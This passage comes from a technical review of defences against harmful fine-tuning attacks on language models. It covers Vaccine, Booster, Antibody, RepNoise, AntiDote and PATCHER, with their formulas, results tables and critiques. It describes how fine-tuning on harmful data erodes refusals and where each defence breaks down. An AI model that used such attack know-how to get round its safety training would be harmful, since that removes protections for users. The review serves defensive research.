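| ρ | Safe-response loss, start of attack | Safe-response loss, end of attack | Unsafe replies | SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0065 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

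With a radius of ρ = 2, the training met its objective, since the attack barely changed the loss on the refusal examples. This resistance did not generalise well to new requests, and almost half of the replies to them were unsafe. A larger radius reduced unsafe replies further but made the model worse at learning the customer's task.

The direction of the shift matters too. When Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shift with random noise, one setting gave 56.0% unsafe replies and only 73.8% accuracy on SST2. In a space with n dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. The noise vector therefore has to be much longer to raise the safe-response loss by the same amount, and it disturbs the model's other behaviour.

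The second pass roughly doubled the time per update, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added about 0.1 gigabytes of memory. When Huang and colleagues computed a new shift only every 100 updates, 51.0% of replies were unsafe, compared with 50.4% for the full method and 59.2% for ordinary refusal training in the same experiment. With a new shift every 10,000 updates, 53.2% were unsafe.

That last figure is hard to explain. Alignment takes 20,000 updates at the default settings, and the published pseudocode applies the shift only to the updates that compute it, which would be two. Two updates seem unlikely to make a model robust throughout a radius. Either the software kept the old shift active between computations, or results vary by several points from run to run.

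### T-Vaccine: choosing the layers

Shifting every layer may be counterproductive. In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that 14.6% of replies were unsafe after an attack when Vaccine shifted only about the first 20 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, compared with 23.8% when it shifted all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size, without trying every combination.

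Their method, T-Vaccine, works as follows.

1. Every 200 updates, one pass over harmful examples measures s_l, the length of the harmful-loss gradient at the output of layer l.
2. For each update, the method draws eight layers at random, giving layer l a probability in proportion to s_l. It freezes the others.
3. A pass over refusal examples computes the shift for the eight layers, with a total length of ρ = 3.
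4. A second pass trains those layers under the shift.

T-Vaccine keeps Vaccine's two passes per update and occasionally adds a third. It needs a small set of harmful answers, 200 in the experiments. Freezing most layers reduces peak memory from 34.3 to 23.5 gigabytes, so training fits on a consumer graphics card.

Liu and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, again mostly from SST2, and 2,000 LoRA steps. The table shows the share of unsafe replies after the attack.

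| Harmful share of the attack data | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

This is better evidence for the general approach than the original Vaccine experiment. Liu and colleagues used a different alignment dataset, and all three models stayed almost completely safe after harmless fine-tuning, so the differences in the lower rows reflect resistance to harmful data. T-Vaccine's accuracy on SST2 averaged 92.0%, against 94.4% with ordinary refusal training. When 40% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, nearly half of T-Vaccine's replies were still unsafe.

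T-Vaccine's benefit varies between models. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it reduced unsafe replies from 68.3% to 25.6% on Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen2-7B, ordinary refusal training already kept unsafe replies at 2.6%, so there was little room for improvement.

The results for different radii do not fit the theory well. With ρ set to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the share of unsafe replies was 14.8%, 16.2%, 15.0%, 19.8%, 10.6% and 16.6%, respectively. If protection came from a region of radius ρ, a larger ρ should give more protection, at least until the training began to damage the model. The scatter suggests that chance differences between runs may be as large as several of the effects Liu and colleagues report. They also did not compare their sampling with a uniform draw of eight layers, so it isn't clear how much the harmful gradient contributes beyond the benefit of training and shifting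 fewer layers at a time.

### VAA: weighting the refusals that fail first

The average loss over all refusal examples can hide a group with high loss. Suppose that after a small change to the weights or activations, 1,600 examples have a loss of 0.1 and 400 have a loss of 2. The average is 0.48, although the model may well fail to refuse the 400.

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), Chen, Han and colleagues look for such a group before alignment. They run a proxy attack on Alpaca instructions mixed with 10% harmful data, and divide the alignment examples into those that the model forgets during this attack and those that it retains. Their method, VAA, then solves a problem of roughly this form:

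minimise over θ: max over q of Σ_k q_k · max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_k(θ + ε)

L_k is the safe-response loss on group k. The weights q_k are non-negative and add up to 1, so maximising over q gives more weight to the group with the highest current loss. In practice, VAA samples that group more often.

VAA shifts the weights, as sharpness-aware minimisation does, and computes the shift from the sampled group's examples. Each shifted update takes two passes. The proxy attack adds a separate training run at the start and makes the defence depend on one guess about the attack, since a different attack might erase different refusals.

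*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* trains all the weights in both the alignment and the attack, so its setup is more demanding in this respect than the Vaccine experiments, which used LoRA. Zloczower and colleagues later attacked VAA with LoRA and purely harmful data. On Zephyr-7B-β, the protected model's StrongREJECT score stayed below 0.07 for all 3,375 steps, but its capability score before the attack was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

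### Flattening a forgetting objective

The same min-max form can protect a restriction on hazardous knowledge. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), Fan, Jia and colleagues replace the safe-response loss with a forgetting loss, which is low when the model finds hazardous answers improbable:

minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε) + λ L_c(θ)

The capability loss L_c is outside the maximum. The threat is relearning, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the material it was supposed to forget.

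For the forgetting loss they use negative preference optimisation, which resembles DPO but has only an answer to avoid:

L_forget = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))

Here π(y) is the model's probability for the hazardous answer y, and π_ref(y) is its probability before unlearning. The gradient is a positive factor times the gradient of log π(y). That factor shrinks towards zero as π(y) falls well below π_ref(y), so training largely stops lowering the probability of an answer that is already improbable, whereas simply maximising the harmful loss would keep lowering it.

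This objective is closer to a simulated attack than Vaccine is. The harmful loss on y is −log π(y), so its gradient g_h points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient of L_forget. For a single hazardous answer, the worst shift is therefore

ε* = −ρ g_h / ‖g_h‖

which is one normalised step of harmful fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware unlearning simulates a one-step attacker and trains the attacked model to remain ignorant. When the method succeeds, the harmful loss stays high throughout the region, whereas Vaccine and VAA act on the harmful loss only indirectly, through refusals.

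The one-step horizon is also its main limitation. An attacker often needs dozens of steps to recover hazardous knowledge, and the objective doesn't account for the later ones. Zloczower and colleagues tested a version they had adapted to harmful BeaverTails answers instead of hazardous biology. The model became more harmful over the course of every attack, but this is weak evidence about how well the original method protects against relearning, since refusing requests and lacking knowledge are different safeguards.

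### LoX: extrapolating the alignment change

LoX, which Perin, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, involves no further training. It starts from the difference between a weight matrix before and after safety alignment, ΔW = W_aligned − W_base. A singular value decomposition writes this difference as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

in which σᵢ measures the size of part i. LoX keeps the k largest parts, on the assumption that they carry most of the safety training, and adds them again with a multiplier α:

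W_LoX = W_aligned + α Σ_{i ≤ k} σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

With α = 1, the model ends up twice as far along those directions as alignment took it, so an attacker who undoes refusals by moving back along them has to travel twice the distance. The released weights may lie further from the edge of a region that was already safe, which does not require the safe-response loss to become flatter in general.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the extrapolation is intended to move the model into a flatter part of the safety landscape, but they did not include LoX in their attacks and measured neither the flatness nor the resistance. The distance argument also assumes that an attack reverses the alignment change along the same directions, whereas an attack may make the model compliant along directions that LoX did not change. LoX has no training stage in which a capability loss term could repair side effects,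 so a developer has to choose k and α by testing the finished model.

### Whether the attack stays within the radius

Once an attack has moved the model further than ρ, refusals survive only if the safe-response loss happens to stay low along the attack's path. Huang and colleagues plotted the drift in activations but did not relate it to ρ. Zloczower and colleagues recorded harmfulness and capability during their attacks, but not how far the model moved.

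The learning rates give a rough estimate of how far each attack could move the weights. Both groups used AdamW, which usually moves each trained weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The learning rates add up to about 0.02 over the 4,000 steps of Huang and colleagues' main attack, and to between 0.017 and 0.17 over Zloczower and colleagues' 3,375 steps, depending on the peak rate. The later attack therefore used fewer steps, and at its lowest rate it could not move the weights much further. The attacks differed more in their data. The later attack used about 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, while those in Huang and colleagues' main experiment used at most 4,000. When most of the data is harmless, much of the weight movement serves the harmless task, so the same amount of movement can affect refusals less.

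Distance in weights can be misleading. If an attacker trains all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the first AdamW step changes each weight by about 10⁻⁵, and the whole vector by 10⁻⁵ × √(8 × 10⁹), or about 0.9. A defence with a radius of 0.1 would lose its formal protection after that one step. Yet one such step rarely removes a model's refusals, even without a defence, because refusals depend mainly on movement along a few directions, and most of the step is in other directions.

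This may be why protection seems to fade gradually instead of ending at a boundary. Huang and colleagues increased the attack data from 500 to 2,500 examples, keeping 5% of them harmful, which lengthened the attack from 2,000 to 10,000 steps. Unsafe replies rose from 41.4% to 55.4% with Vaccine and from 49.6% to 61.4% with ordinary refusal training. Vaccine kept most of its advantage, but it was less safe after the longest attack than the ordinary model was after the shortest. In Zloczower and colleagues' tests, every model protected with Vaccine, VAA or the adapted unlearning method ended up more harmful than at release.

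## Weakening the gradient that harmful data produces

Training a model to keep refusing after its weights shift can leave the harmful loss as steep as before. A developer who has harmful examples can also reduce that slope directly, so that harmful data in a later attack changes the model less.

### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, began by fine-tuning an aligned Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data or purely on SST2, the sentiment task from the Vaccine experiments. The harmful data sharply lowered the harmful loss, even on harmful examples outside the training set, while SST2 raised it slightly. They concluded that a defence should reduce how far each harmful step lowers the harmful loss, and chose the objective

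minimise over θ: L_s(θ) + λ [L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − α g/‖g‖)]

As before, L_s is the safe-response loss and g is the gradient of the harmful loss L_h. The bracket is the fall in the harmful loss after one simulated attack step of length α, which BECON also penalises, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. To second order, the fall is

α‖g‖ − ½ α² gᵀHg/‖g‖²

For small α the first term dominates, so Booster approximately penalises the slope of the harmful loss. The second term slightly rewards upward curvature along the gradient, because this curvature makes a step down the gradient reduce the harmful loss by less.

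The exact gradient of the penalty contains second derivatives, since the direction of the simulated step changes with θ. Booster ignores that change and uses

θ ← θ − η [∇L_s(θ) + λ (∇L_h(θ) − ∇L_h(θ − α g/‖g‖))]

The difference between the two harmful gradients is about αHg/‖g‖, which is also the gradient of α‖g‖. So the developer gets the effect of the Hessian without computing it, and the shortcut loses nothing to leading order. With MAML's unnormalised steps, the same shortcut kept only half of the incentive to reduce the slope. Normalisation fixes the length of the step, so only its direction can change, and a small change in direction barely affects how far the loss falls.

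TAR is designed to keep the attacked model's predictions on restricted text uncertain, whereas Booster only limits how far the harmful loss falls. Huang and colleagues first tried to raise the attacked model's cross-entropy directly, but the harmful loss exploded and the model repeated a single word regardless of the prompt. Booster's penalty removes the incentive to inflate the loss, because raising it equally before and after the simulated attack step leaves the penalty unchanged.

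For the same reason, the penalty does not require the harmful loss to be high. At the start of an attack, the Booster model's harmful loss was lower than that of a model with ordinary refusal training. Booster's loss then fell slowly, and after 2,000 steps the ordinary model's loss was much lower. Booster therefore flattens the harmful loss, but at a lower level than "flat at a high value" suggests.

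### Results, sensitivity and cost

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B with 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers. The attack ran for 2,000 LoRA steps on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2. The table shows the share of unsafe replies to 1,000 harmful requests.

| Harmful share of the attack data | Ordinary refusal training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
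| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Accuracy on SST2 averaged 93.0% with Booster and 90.4% with ordinary refusal training, so the defence did not hinder the customer's task. On newer models, with 10% harmful data, Booster reduced unsafe replies from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. It helped much less when the harmless data came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, reducing unsafe replies from 40.7% to 36.7%. That attack made 100 passes over the data instead of 20, so either its length or the broader data could explain the difference.

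In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues point out that the alignment, attack and evaluation datasets in these experiments overlap. When they repeated the SST2 test with separate datasets and 20% harmful data, Booster reduced unsafe replies from 36.3% to 14.3%. This is about the same proportional reduction as in the original test, so the overlap does not seem to explain Booster's advantage.

The method is sensitive to its settings, however. The next table shows attacks with 10% harmful data.

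| Step length α, with λ = 5 | Unsafe replies | Weight λ, with α = 0.1 | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 31.8% | 0.1 | 25.6% |
| 0.01 | 4.7% | 5 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 72.4% | 50 | 23.4% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 100 | 77.2% |

When either setting is high, the protected model is far less safe than one trained with no penalty. Huang and colleagues suggest that a very long step no longer resembles a real attack step, and that a heavy penalty interferes with refusal training. Another possible cause is the term −ηλ∇L_h(θ) in the update rule, which is itself a step of harmful fine-tuning. The second harmful gradient nearly cancels this term when α is small, but a larger α leaves a remainder. Because λ multiplies that remainder, the developer may be training the model to comply with harmful requests.

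A related problem may arise when the defender has very few harmful examples. Fifty were enough to keep unsafe replies at 5.1%, but the figure was 54.0% with 20 examples and 65.9% with five. A model can memorise a few harmful answers, and the penalty also vanishes when the harmful loss reaches its minimum. Booster also seems to need many refusals. When Nguyen and colleagues cut both datasets from 4,972 examples to 1,000, unsafe replies after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 9.1% to 43.5%.

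Each Booster update takes three forward-backward passes, one on refusals and two on harmful answers. Alignment with Booster took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 for ordinary refusal training and 1.06 for Vaccine. It used 57.9 gigabytes of memory instead of 49.3.

### Antibody's two stages

Nguyen and colleagues arrive at almost the same update from a different starting point. Among all models for which the harmful loss is flat, they look for the one with the lowest safe-response loss. They estimate the lowest harmful loss within the radius by taking one normalised step, which turns their measure of flatness into Booster's penalty. The main difference is that Antibody recalculates the weight of the penalty at every update:

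λ_t = max(0, ξ − g_fᵀg_s/‖g_f‖²)

Here g_f is the gradient of the flatness penalty, g_s is the gradient of the safe-response loss, and ξ is 5 in the experiments. If the two gradients are at right angles, the weight λ_t is 5, which is Booster's default. The weight falls when refusal training already flattens the harmful loss and rises when refusal training makes that loss steeper.

The alignment stage also has a refusal term, which shifts the model by one normalised gradient step on harmful data and trains the shifted model to answer harmful requests with a generic refusal. The purpose of this term is anchoring.

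The second stage takes place while a customer's data is training the model. For each request x with an uploaded answer y, the provider computes

r = log [π(y | x)/π(y_r | x)]

where y_r is a generic refusal and π is the current model's probability. An aligned model should find a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples should receive low scores. The provider weights each example in proportion to eʳ within its batch. An example that scores 5 below another therefore gets 1/148 of its weight.

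Like RefusalGuard, this second stage helps only when a provider runs the training. Nguyen and colleagues added the parts one at a time and attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K.

| Version | Unsafe replies | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatness term | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flatness term and reweighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
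| Flatness term, reweighting and refusal term | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Only the first two rows describe models without the provider's help. The refusal term would also remain in released weights, and Nguyen and colleagues added it to Booster to test it without reweighting. It lowered unsafe replies from 9.1% to 5.3% after an attack with 1,000 examples, but raised them from 44.5% to 48.5% after an attack with 2,500. The 1.2% therefore applies to fine-tuning services, while an open release would get roughly the same protection as Booster provides.

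It is also unclear whether the adaptive weight works better than a fixed one. Nguyen and colleagues report that adding it to Booster reduced unsafe replies from 15.9% to 9.0% when the harmless data came from AGNEWS, a news-classification task. But in the GSM8K test, 13.0% of replies were unsafe with the flatness term and adaptive weight, compared with 9.1% with ordinary Booster.

Even with the full method, 24.2% of replies were unsafe after fine-tuning on AlpacaEval with harmful data mixed in. Protection also weakened markedly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, though a provider can refuse to train at such a rate.

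### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, had proposed a defence for released weights a few months before Booster. Their method, RepNoise, tries to make the gradient less informative. It minimises

L_c(θ) + γ L_noise(θ) − β L_h(θ)

The first term preserves performance on harmless examples, and the last raises the harmful loss. L_noise measures how far each layer's activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. γ and β weight the two defensive terms.

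In a layer that computes Wz from activations z, the gradient for W is the product of z and an error signal from the layers above. Noise might help because, if z carried no information about the harmful text, changing W to fit one harmful answer would do little to fit another.

Rosati and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If later layers see only the activations Z, their output Y cannot reveal more about the text X than Z does:

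I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

Raising the loss on harmful data may only train the last layers to suppress harmful answers, while earlier layers keep the information needed to produce them. The noise term is meant to remove that information.

This argument has two gaps. First, the loss used in practice compares a whole collection of activations with Gaussian noise, and the collection can look random even if each activation still depends on its text. Second, the inequality describes the model before the attack, but an attacker can retrain the layers that produce Z.

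In the theory behind RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues model the probability that training will reach harmful weights, and they treat larger gradients along the way, not smaller ones, as making those weights harder to reach. This is nearly the opposite of Booster's aim, and plain gradient descent moves further when the gradient is larger. Their formula leaves out training noise and a term related to curvature. As printed, it also makes reaching harmful weights more likely when the starting harmful loss is higher, which conflicts with how they use it. The support for RepNoise therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

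In the first tests of RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. On a classifier's harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without the noise term, the defended model reached between 0.26 and 0.77, so the noise term seems to have provided most of the resistance. RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score only from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn several harmless text-generation tasks.

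Protection also depended on changing the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first ten layers during defence training, even the weakest attack raised the score to 0.73. This supports their view that a defence confined to the last layers is superficial, though it doesn't show that RepNoise erased the information.

RepNoise still worked against types of harm left out of its training, as long as the examples came from BeaverTails. A different set of harmful questions, a higher learning rate or more data could defeat it, and its results were sensitive to its settings. In Huang and colleagues' main test with 10% harmful data, 32.1% of replies were unsafe with RepNoise, only slightly below the 33.7% with ordinary refusal training.

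### Combining activation and weight shifts

VaccineBooster, which Akram and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines Vaccine's activation shift with Booster's weight shift in one update. It first computes the gradient on harmful data, takes a simulated harmful step, computes that gradient again and restores the weights. It then computes the gradient on safe responses with shifted activations and adds λ times the difference between the two harmful gradients. Each update takes about four forward-backward passes.

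Huang and colleagues had already tried a similar combination, using 500 refusals for alignment. Averaged over five attack sizes, the share of unsafe replies was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Adding Vaccine to Booster gave a little more protection, but the combined model still gave 68.7% unsafe replies after the largest attack.

Akram and colleagues measured refusals and content separately. They attacked Llama-2-7B with 500 purely harmful examples and tested it on ten harmful requests. They measured content with a moderation score from OpenAI's moderation service, where a lower score means safer content.

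| Defence | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine part only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster part only | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |

All three models refused every request before the attack. Afterwards, the combination produced the safest content but the fewest refusals. Akram and colleagues suggest that the activation shift mainly affects what the model writes, while the weight shift preserves its refusals.

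The evidence for firmer refusals is very weak. The gap between 50% and 20% is three replies, and a second run of the combined method, with identical settings, refused 40% of requests. The moderation score was more stable, at 0.329 in the second run, and it fell to 0.221 with the activation shift at double strength. This gives some support to the claim about safer content. But the comparison did not include an undefended model, so we can't tell how much either part improved on ordinary refusal training.

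The Booster part was also probably too weak for a fair test. Akram and colleagues set λ to 0.001 by default, 5,000 times lower than in the original method. Huang and colleagues had found only a modest benefit even at 0.1. Unless the two implementations scale their losses very differently, the model with only the Booster part was close to one with ordinary refusal training. Raising λ to 0.1 in the combined method lowered the moderation score to 0.283 but left refusals at 30%, so it gave no evidence that the weight shift makes refusals firmer.

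### How long a small gradient lasts

Booster, VaccineBooster and Antibody's alignment stage evaluate the harmful gradient only at the current weights and one short step away. If an attack then changes the weights by d, the gradient becomes approximately g + Hd, where g is the harmful gradient at the current weights and H is the Hessian of the harmful loss. This sum can be large even when g is tiny.

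Negative curvature makes the problem worse. Suppose the harmful loss near the released weights is −½σx², with ησ = 0.1. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies x, and hence the gradient, by 1.1. After 50 steps the gradient is 117 times its original size. A defender who makes the starting gradient 100 times smaller delays this attack by only about 48 steps.

Adaptive optimisers weaken the protection further. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so if every gradient shrinks by the same factor, the weights still move as far. Each step lowers the harmful loss by less at first, but the attacker leaves the flat region as quickly as before. Akram and colleagues' attack trained about 25 million weights. At its peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, one AdamW step can move the weight vector by about 0.1, which is the length of the harmful step in their defence.

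This matters less when most of the data is harmless. The harmless examples then largely determine how AdamW scales its steps, and a weak harmful gradient has little influence on the direction of those steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that Antibody's alignment stage made harmful gradients smaller than harmless ones before fine-tuning began. This is useful to a provider whose customers upload mixed data. The Booster and Antibody experiments both used at most 25% harmful examples. When an attacker fine-tunes open weights on purely harmful data, there are no larger harmless gradients to outweigh the harmful ones.

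Longer attacks wear down the protection even with mixed data. Huang and colleagues increased the number of examples while keeping 10% of them harmful:

| Examples | Attack steps | Unsafe replies, ordinary refusal training | Unsafe replies, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
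| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

Models trained with Booster gave about 34% unsafe replies after 4,000 fine-tuning steps, a level that models with ordinary refusal training reached after 2,000. Booster roughly doubled the number of steps the attack needed but did not stop it. The delay was still far longer than expected from a penalty based on only one simulated step. The larger datasets also contained more distinct harmful examples, so the number of steps may not be the only reason safety declined.

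Simulating many steps, as TAR does, would show the defender more of the attack, but every update would require more computation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small harmful gradients can accumulate over many updates, and they instead introduced the reweighting stage to limit this accumulation during a provider's fine-tuning.

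## Simulating stronger attackers at lower cost

Longer simulated attacks make it less practical to run a new one for every defence update. TAR's training for hazardous knowledge already took 48,000 attack steps. At 300 steps per attack, a defence that needs 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million attack steps. AntiDote instead trains a second network to produce attacks without any fine-tuning, while PATCHER runs a long attack only occasionally and reuses the result.

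### AntiDote: a network that generates the attack

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated fine-tuning run with a hypernetwork, meaning a network that outputs weights for another network. (An unrelated method from 2024, also called Antidote, prunes weights after fine-tuning.)

The defended model first processes a harmful request x. The hypernetwork takes the activations from one of the model's layers, combines them into a single representation, and converts this into two thin matrices, U and V. Adding their product VU to the layer's weights gives an attacked model like one produced by LoRA fine-tuning, without any training steps.

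Let y_r be a refusal, y_h a harmful answer to the same request, and π_a the probability that the attacked model gives to an answer. The margin by which the attacked model prefers the refusal is

m = log π_a(y_r | x) − log π_a(y_h | x)

The two networks then minimise

hypernetwork: −log σ(−m)

defended model: −log σ(m) + 0.8 L_c(θ) + 0.3 D(θ)

Here σ is the function from the DPO loss, L_c is the capability loss, and D measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from those of the original model. Training alternates between the two networks:

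1. The defender freezes the model and updates the hypernetwork a fixed number of times, so that its patches become better at making the model prefer harmful answers.
2. The defender freezes the hypernetwork and updates the model the same number of times. Each update computes the safety term with a patch attached, then removes the patch and computes the other two terms on the clean model.
3. The cycle repeats for eight passes through the data. The model's own changes are a LoRA addition of rank 16, which the defender merges into the weights before release.

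The gradient of the safety term with respect to m has size σ(−m), which is close to 1 when the patch has made the model prefer the harmful answer and close to 0 when the patch has failed. The defence therefore corrects most strongly for successful attacks, as TAR's entropy loss does. But like TAR's objective for refusals, it does not require harmful answers to become improbable.

Sanyal and colleagues also argue that their method avoids the biased gradients of the first-order approximation, because the defender can differentiate through the hypernetwork. The gradient is exact for the hypernetwork's attack, but that attack may not resemble a real one. The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one in that it can make a new patch for every request, whereas someone who fine-tunes the model needs a single change that works for all of them. It is weaker in that it produces only low-rank patches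 and never simulates a training run over hundreds of steps. Zloczower and colleagues count AntiDote among the defences built around a limited model of the attacker, but did not attack it themselves.

### AntiDote's results

The main claim for AntiDote is that it withstands 52 attacks. The published list has 50 entries, and none changes the model's weights, so they provide little evidence of tamper resistance. Most are ways of phrasing or disguising a request, such as role-play and encoded text, and some are categories of harmful content. The results are good evidence that AntiDote resists such prompts, since the share of unsafe replies was 14% or less for all but two of the attacks, which reached 26% and 28%.

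In a separate test, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models of 0.6 to 27 billion weights on data that was 20% harmful. Between 5.1% and 9.8% of replies were unsafe with AntiDote, compared with 8.1% to 13.5% with Booster and 31.5% to 44.2% with ordinary safety training. In nine of the ten models, accuracy after fine-tuning was also slightly higher with AntiDote than with ordinary safety training. But the paper doesn't give the attack's length or learning rate, or say whether it changed all the weights or used LoRA, so the result can't be tied to a particular attack budget.

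The figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen-2.5-7B after an attack with 20% harmful data, one table gives 6.9% unsafe replies with AntiDote and another gives 20.1%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figure is 9.8% in one place and 5.1% in another. AntiDote's advantage over Booster is usually only two to five percentage points, so discrepancies of this size could easily account for it.

Sanyal and colleagues' baseline figures for Llama-3.2-3B are 33.7% unsafe replies with ordinary safety training, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. Huang and colleagues had reported exactly these three values in the Booster experiments, for a different model (Llama-2-7B) and an attack with half the share of harmful data. Sanyal and colleagues do not comment on the match. If they carried the values over, the methods in their table did not all face the same attack.

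Two further experiments removed parts of the method. In one, the hypernetwork received a fixed encoding of the request instead of the model's activations, and unsafe replies on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 5.7% to 33.1%, about the same as with ordinary safety training. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to attacks becoming outdated as the defence improves if they ignore the model's current state. This can hardly be the whole reason, because this hypernetwork still trains against the current model in every cycle. In the other, they computed the capability loss with the patch attached. Safety hardly changed, but accuracy fell by about five points. We would expect this drop, because the developer releases the model without the patch and this version never trains the unpatched model on ordinary tasks.

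### PATCHER: reusing one long attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) keeps the real fine-tuning attack but rarely runs it. Its method, PATCHER, repeats the following cycle 15 times.

1. Starting from the current weights θ, a simulated attacker fine-tunes all the weights on harmful answers for 300 steps and reaches θ_att.
2. The defender stores the total change, δ = θ_att − θ.
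3. For the next 1,000 updates, the defender keeps δ fixed and changes θ to minimise

α L_s(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L_s(θ)

L_s is the safe-response loss, and α (0.5 by default) divides the weight between the attacked model and the model the developer will release. The whole procedure takes 15,000 defence updates but only 4,500 attack steps, less than a tenth as many as TAR's training for hazardous knowledge.

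The objective resembles that of the sharpness-aware methods, but it shifts the weights differently. PATCHER uses the shift produced by 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, which can go much further than a single gradient step and in a more realistic direction. Each δ covers only one direction, so the defence has to generalise from 15 of them. It seems to do so to some extent, because the safe-response loss rises more slowly in later simulated attacks than in earlier ones, even though each attack draws new random harmful examples. The harmful loss also stays higher during these attacks than with ordinary safety training, although no term in the objective raises it.

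### What the two propositions establish

PATCHER comes with two mathematical results about the error in the defender's gradient. Suppose a real attack takes N steps of plain gradient descent, and the simulated attack takes K ≤ N steps with the same data and learning rate η. The defender would like to know g*, the exact gradient of the safe-response loss after the real attack with respect to the starting weights. It uses ĝ instead, the gradient at the weights that the simulated attack reached. The relative error is

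e = ‖ĝ − g*‖ / ‖g*‖

If e is below 1, a small enough update still lowers the safe-response loss after the real attack.

The first proposition concerns the length of the simulated attack. It assumes that the curvature of the harmful loss is at most M_h in any direction and that of the safe-response loss at most M_s. It also assumes that, from step K to step N, the harmful gradient is never more than G times as long as the safe-response gradient. For small η, the error then satisfies

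e ≤ η [M_h N + M_s G (N − K)] + O(η²)

where O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η². A longer simulated attack makes N − K smaller and so tightens the limit.

The second proposition concerns reuse. It assumes that K = N and that the defender has already made n updates with the same δ. The limit becomes

e ≤ B + η² M_h M_s K n + O(η³), with B = (1 − ηM_h)^(−K) − 1

Reuse affects only the η² term, whereas B is roughly ηM_hK. This suggests that reuse adds little to the existing error when steps are small.

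These results give a reason to try the method, but they do not show that its gradients are accurate in practice. Even when K = N, the error from the first-order approximation remains and can be very large. With ηM_h = 0.1 and 64 steps, as in the one-dimensional example above, B is about 850. For an attack of 2,000 steps, B falls below 1 only if ηM_h is less than about 0.00035, far below the limit of 2 for plain gradient descent. If η shrinks while the number of steps stays fixed, the attack also barely moves the model, which is the opposite of the situation PATCHER addresses.

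The reuse term may not be small either. It is roughly B multiplied by ηM_s n, so with 1,000 reuses it matches B when ηM_s is 0.001. Both results are upper bounds for plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW.

### Results against 2,000-step attacks

PATCHER's developers tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the base model to follow ordinary instructions, then applied each defence. The attack fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps, almost seven times as many as the simulated attack, on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table shows attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with harmful examples from three different collections. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from BeaverTails.

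| Defence | Attack data from BeaverTails | From PKU-SafeRLHF | From Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

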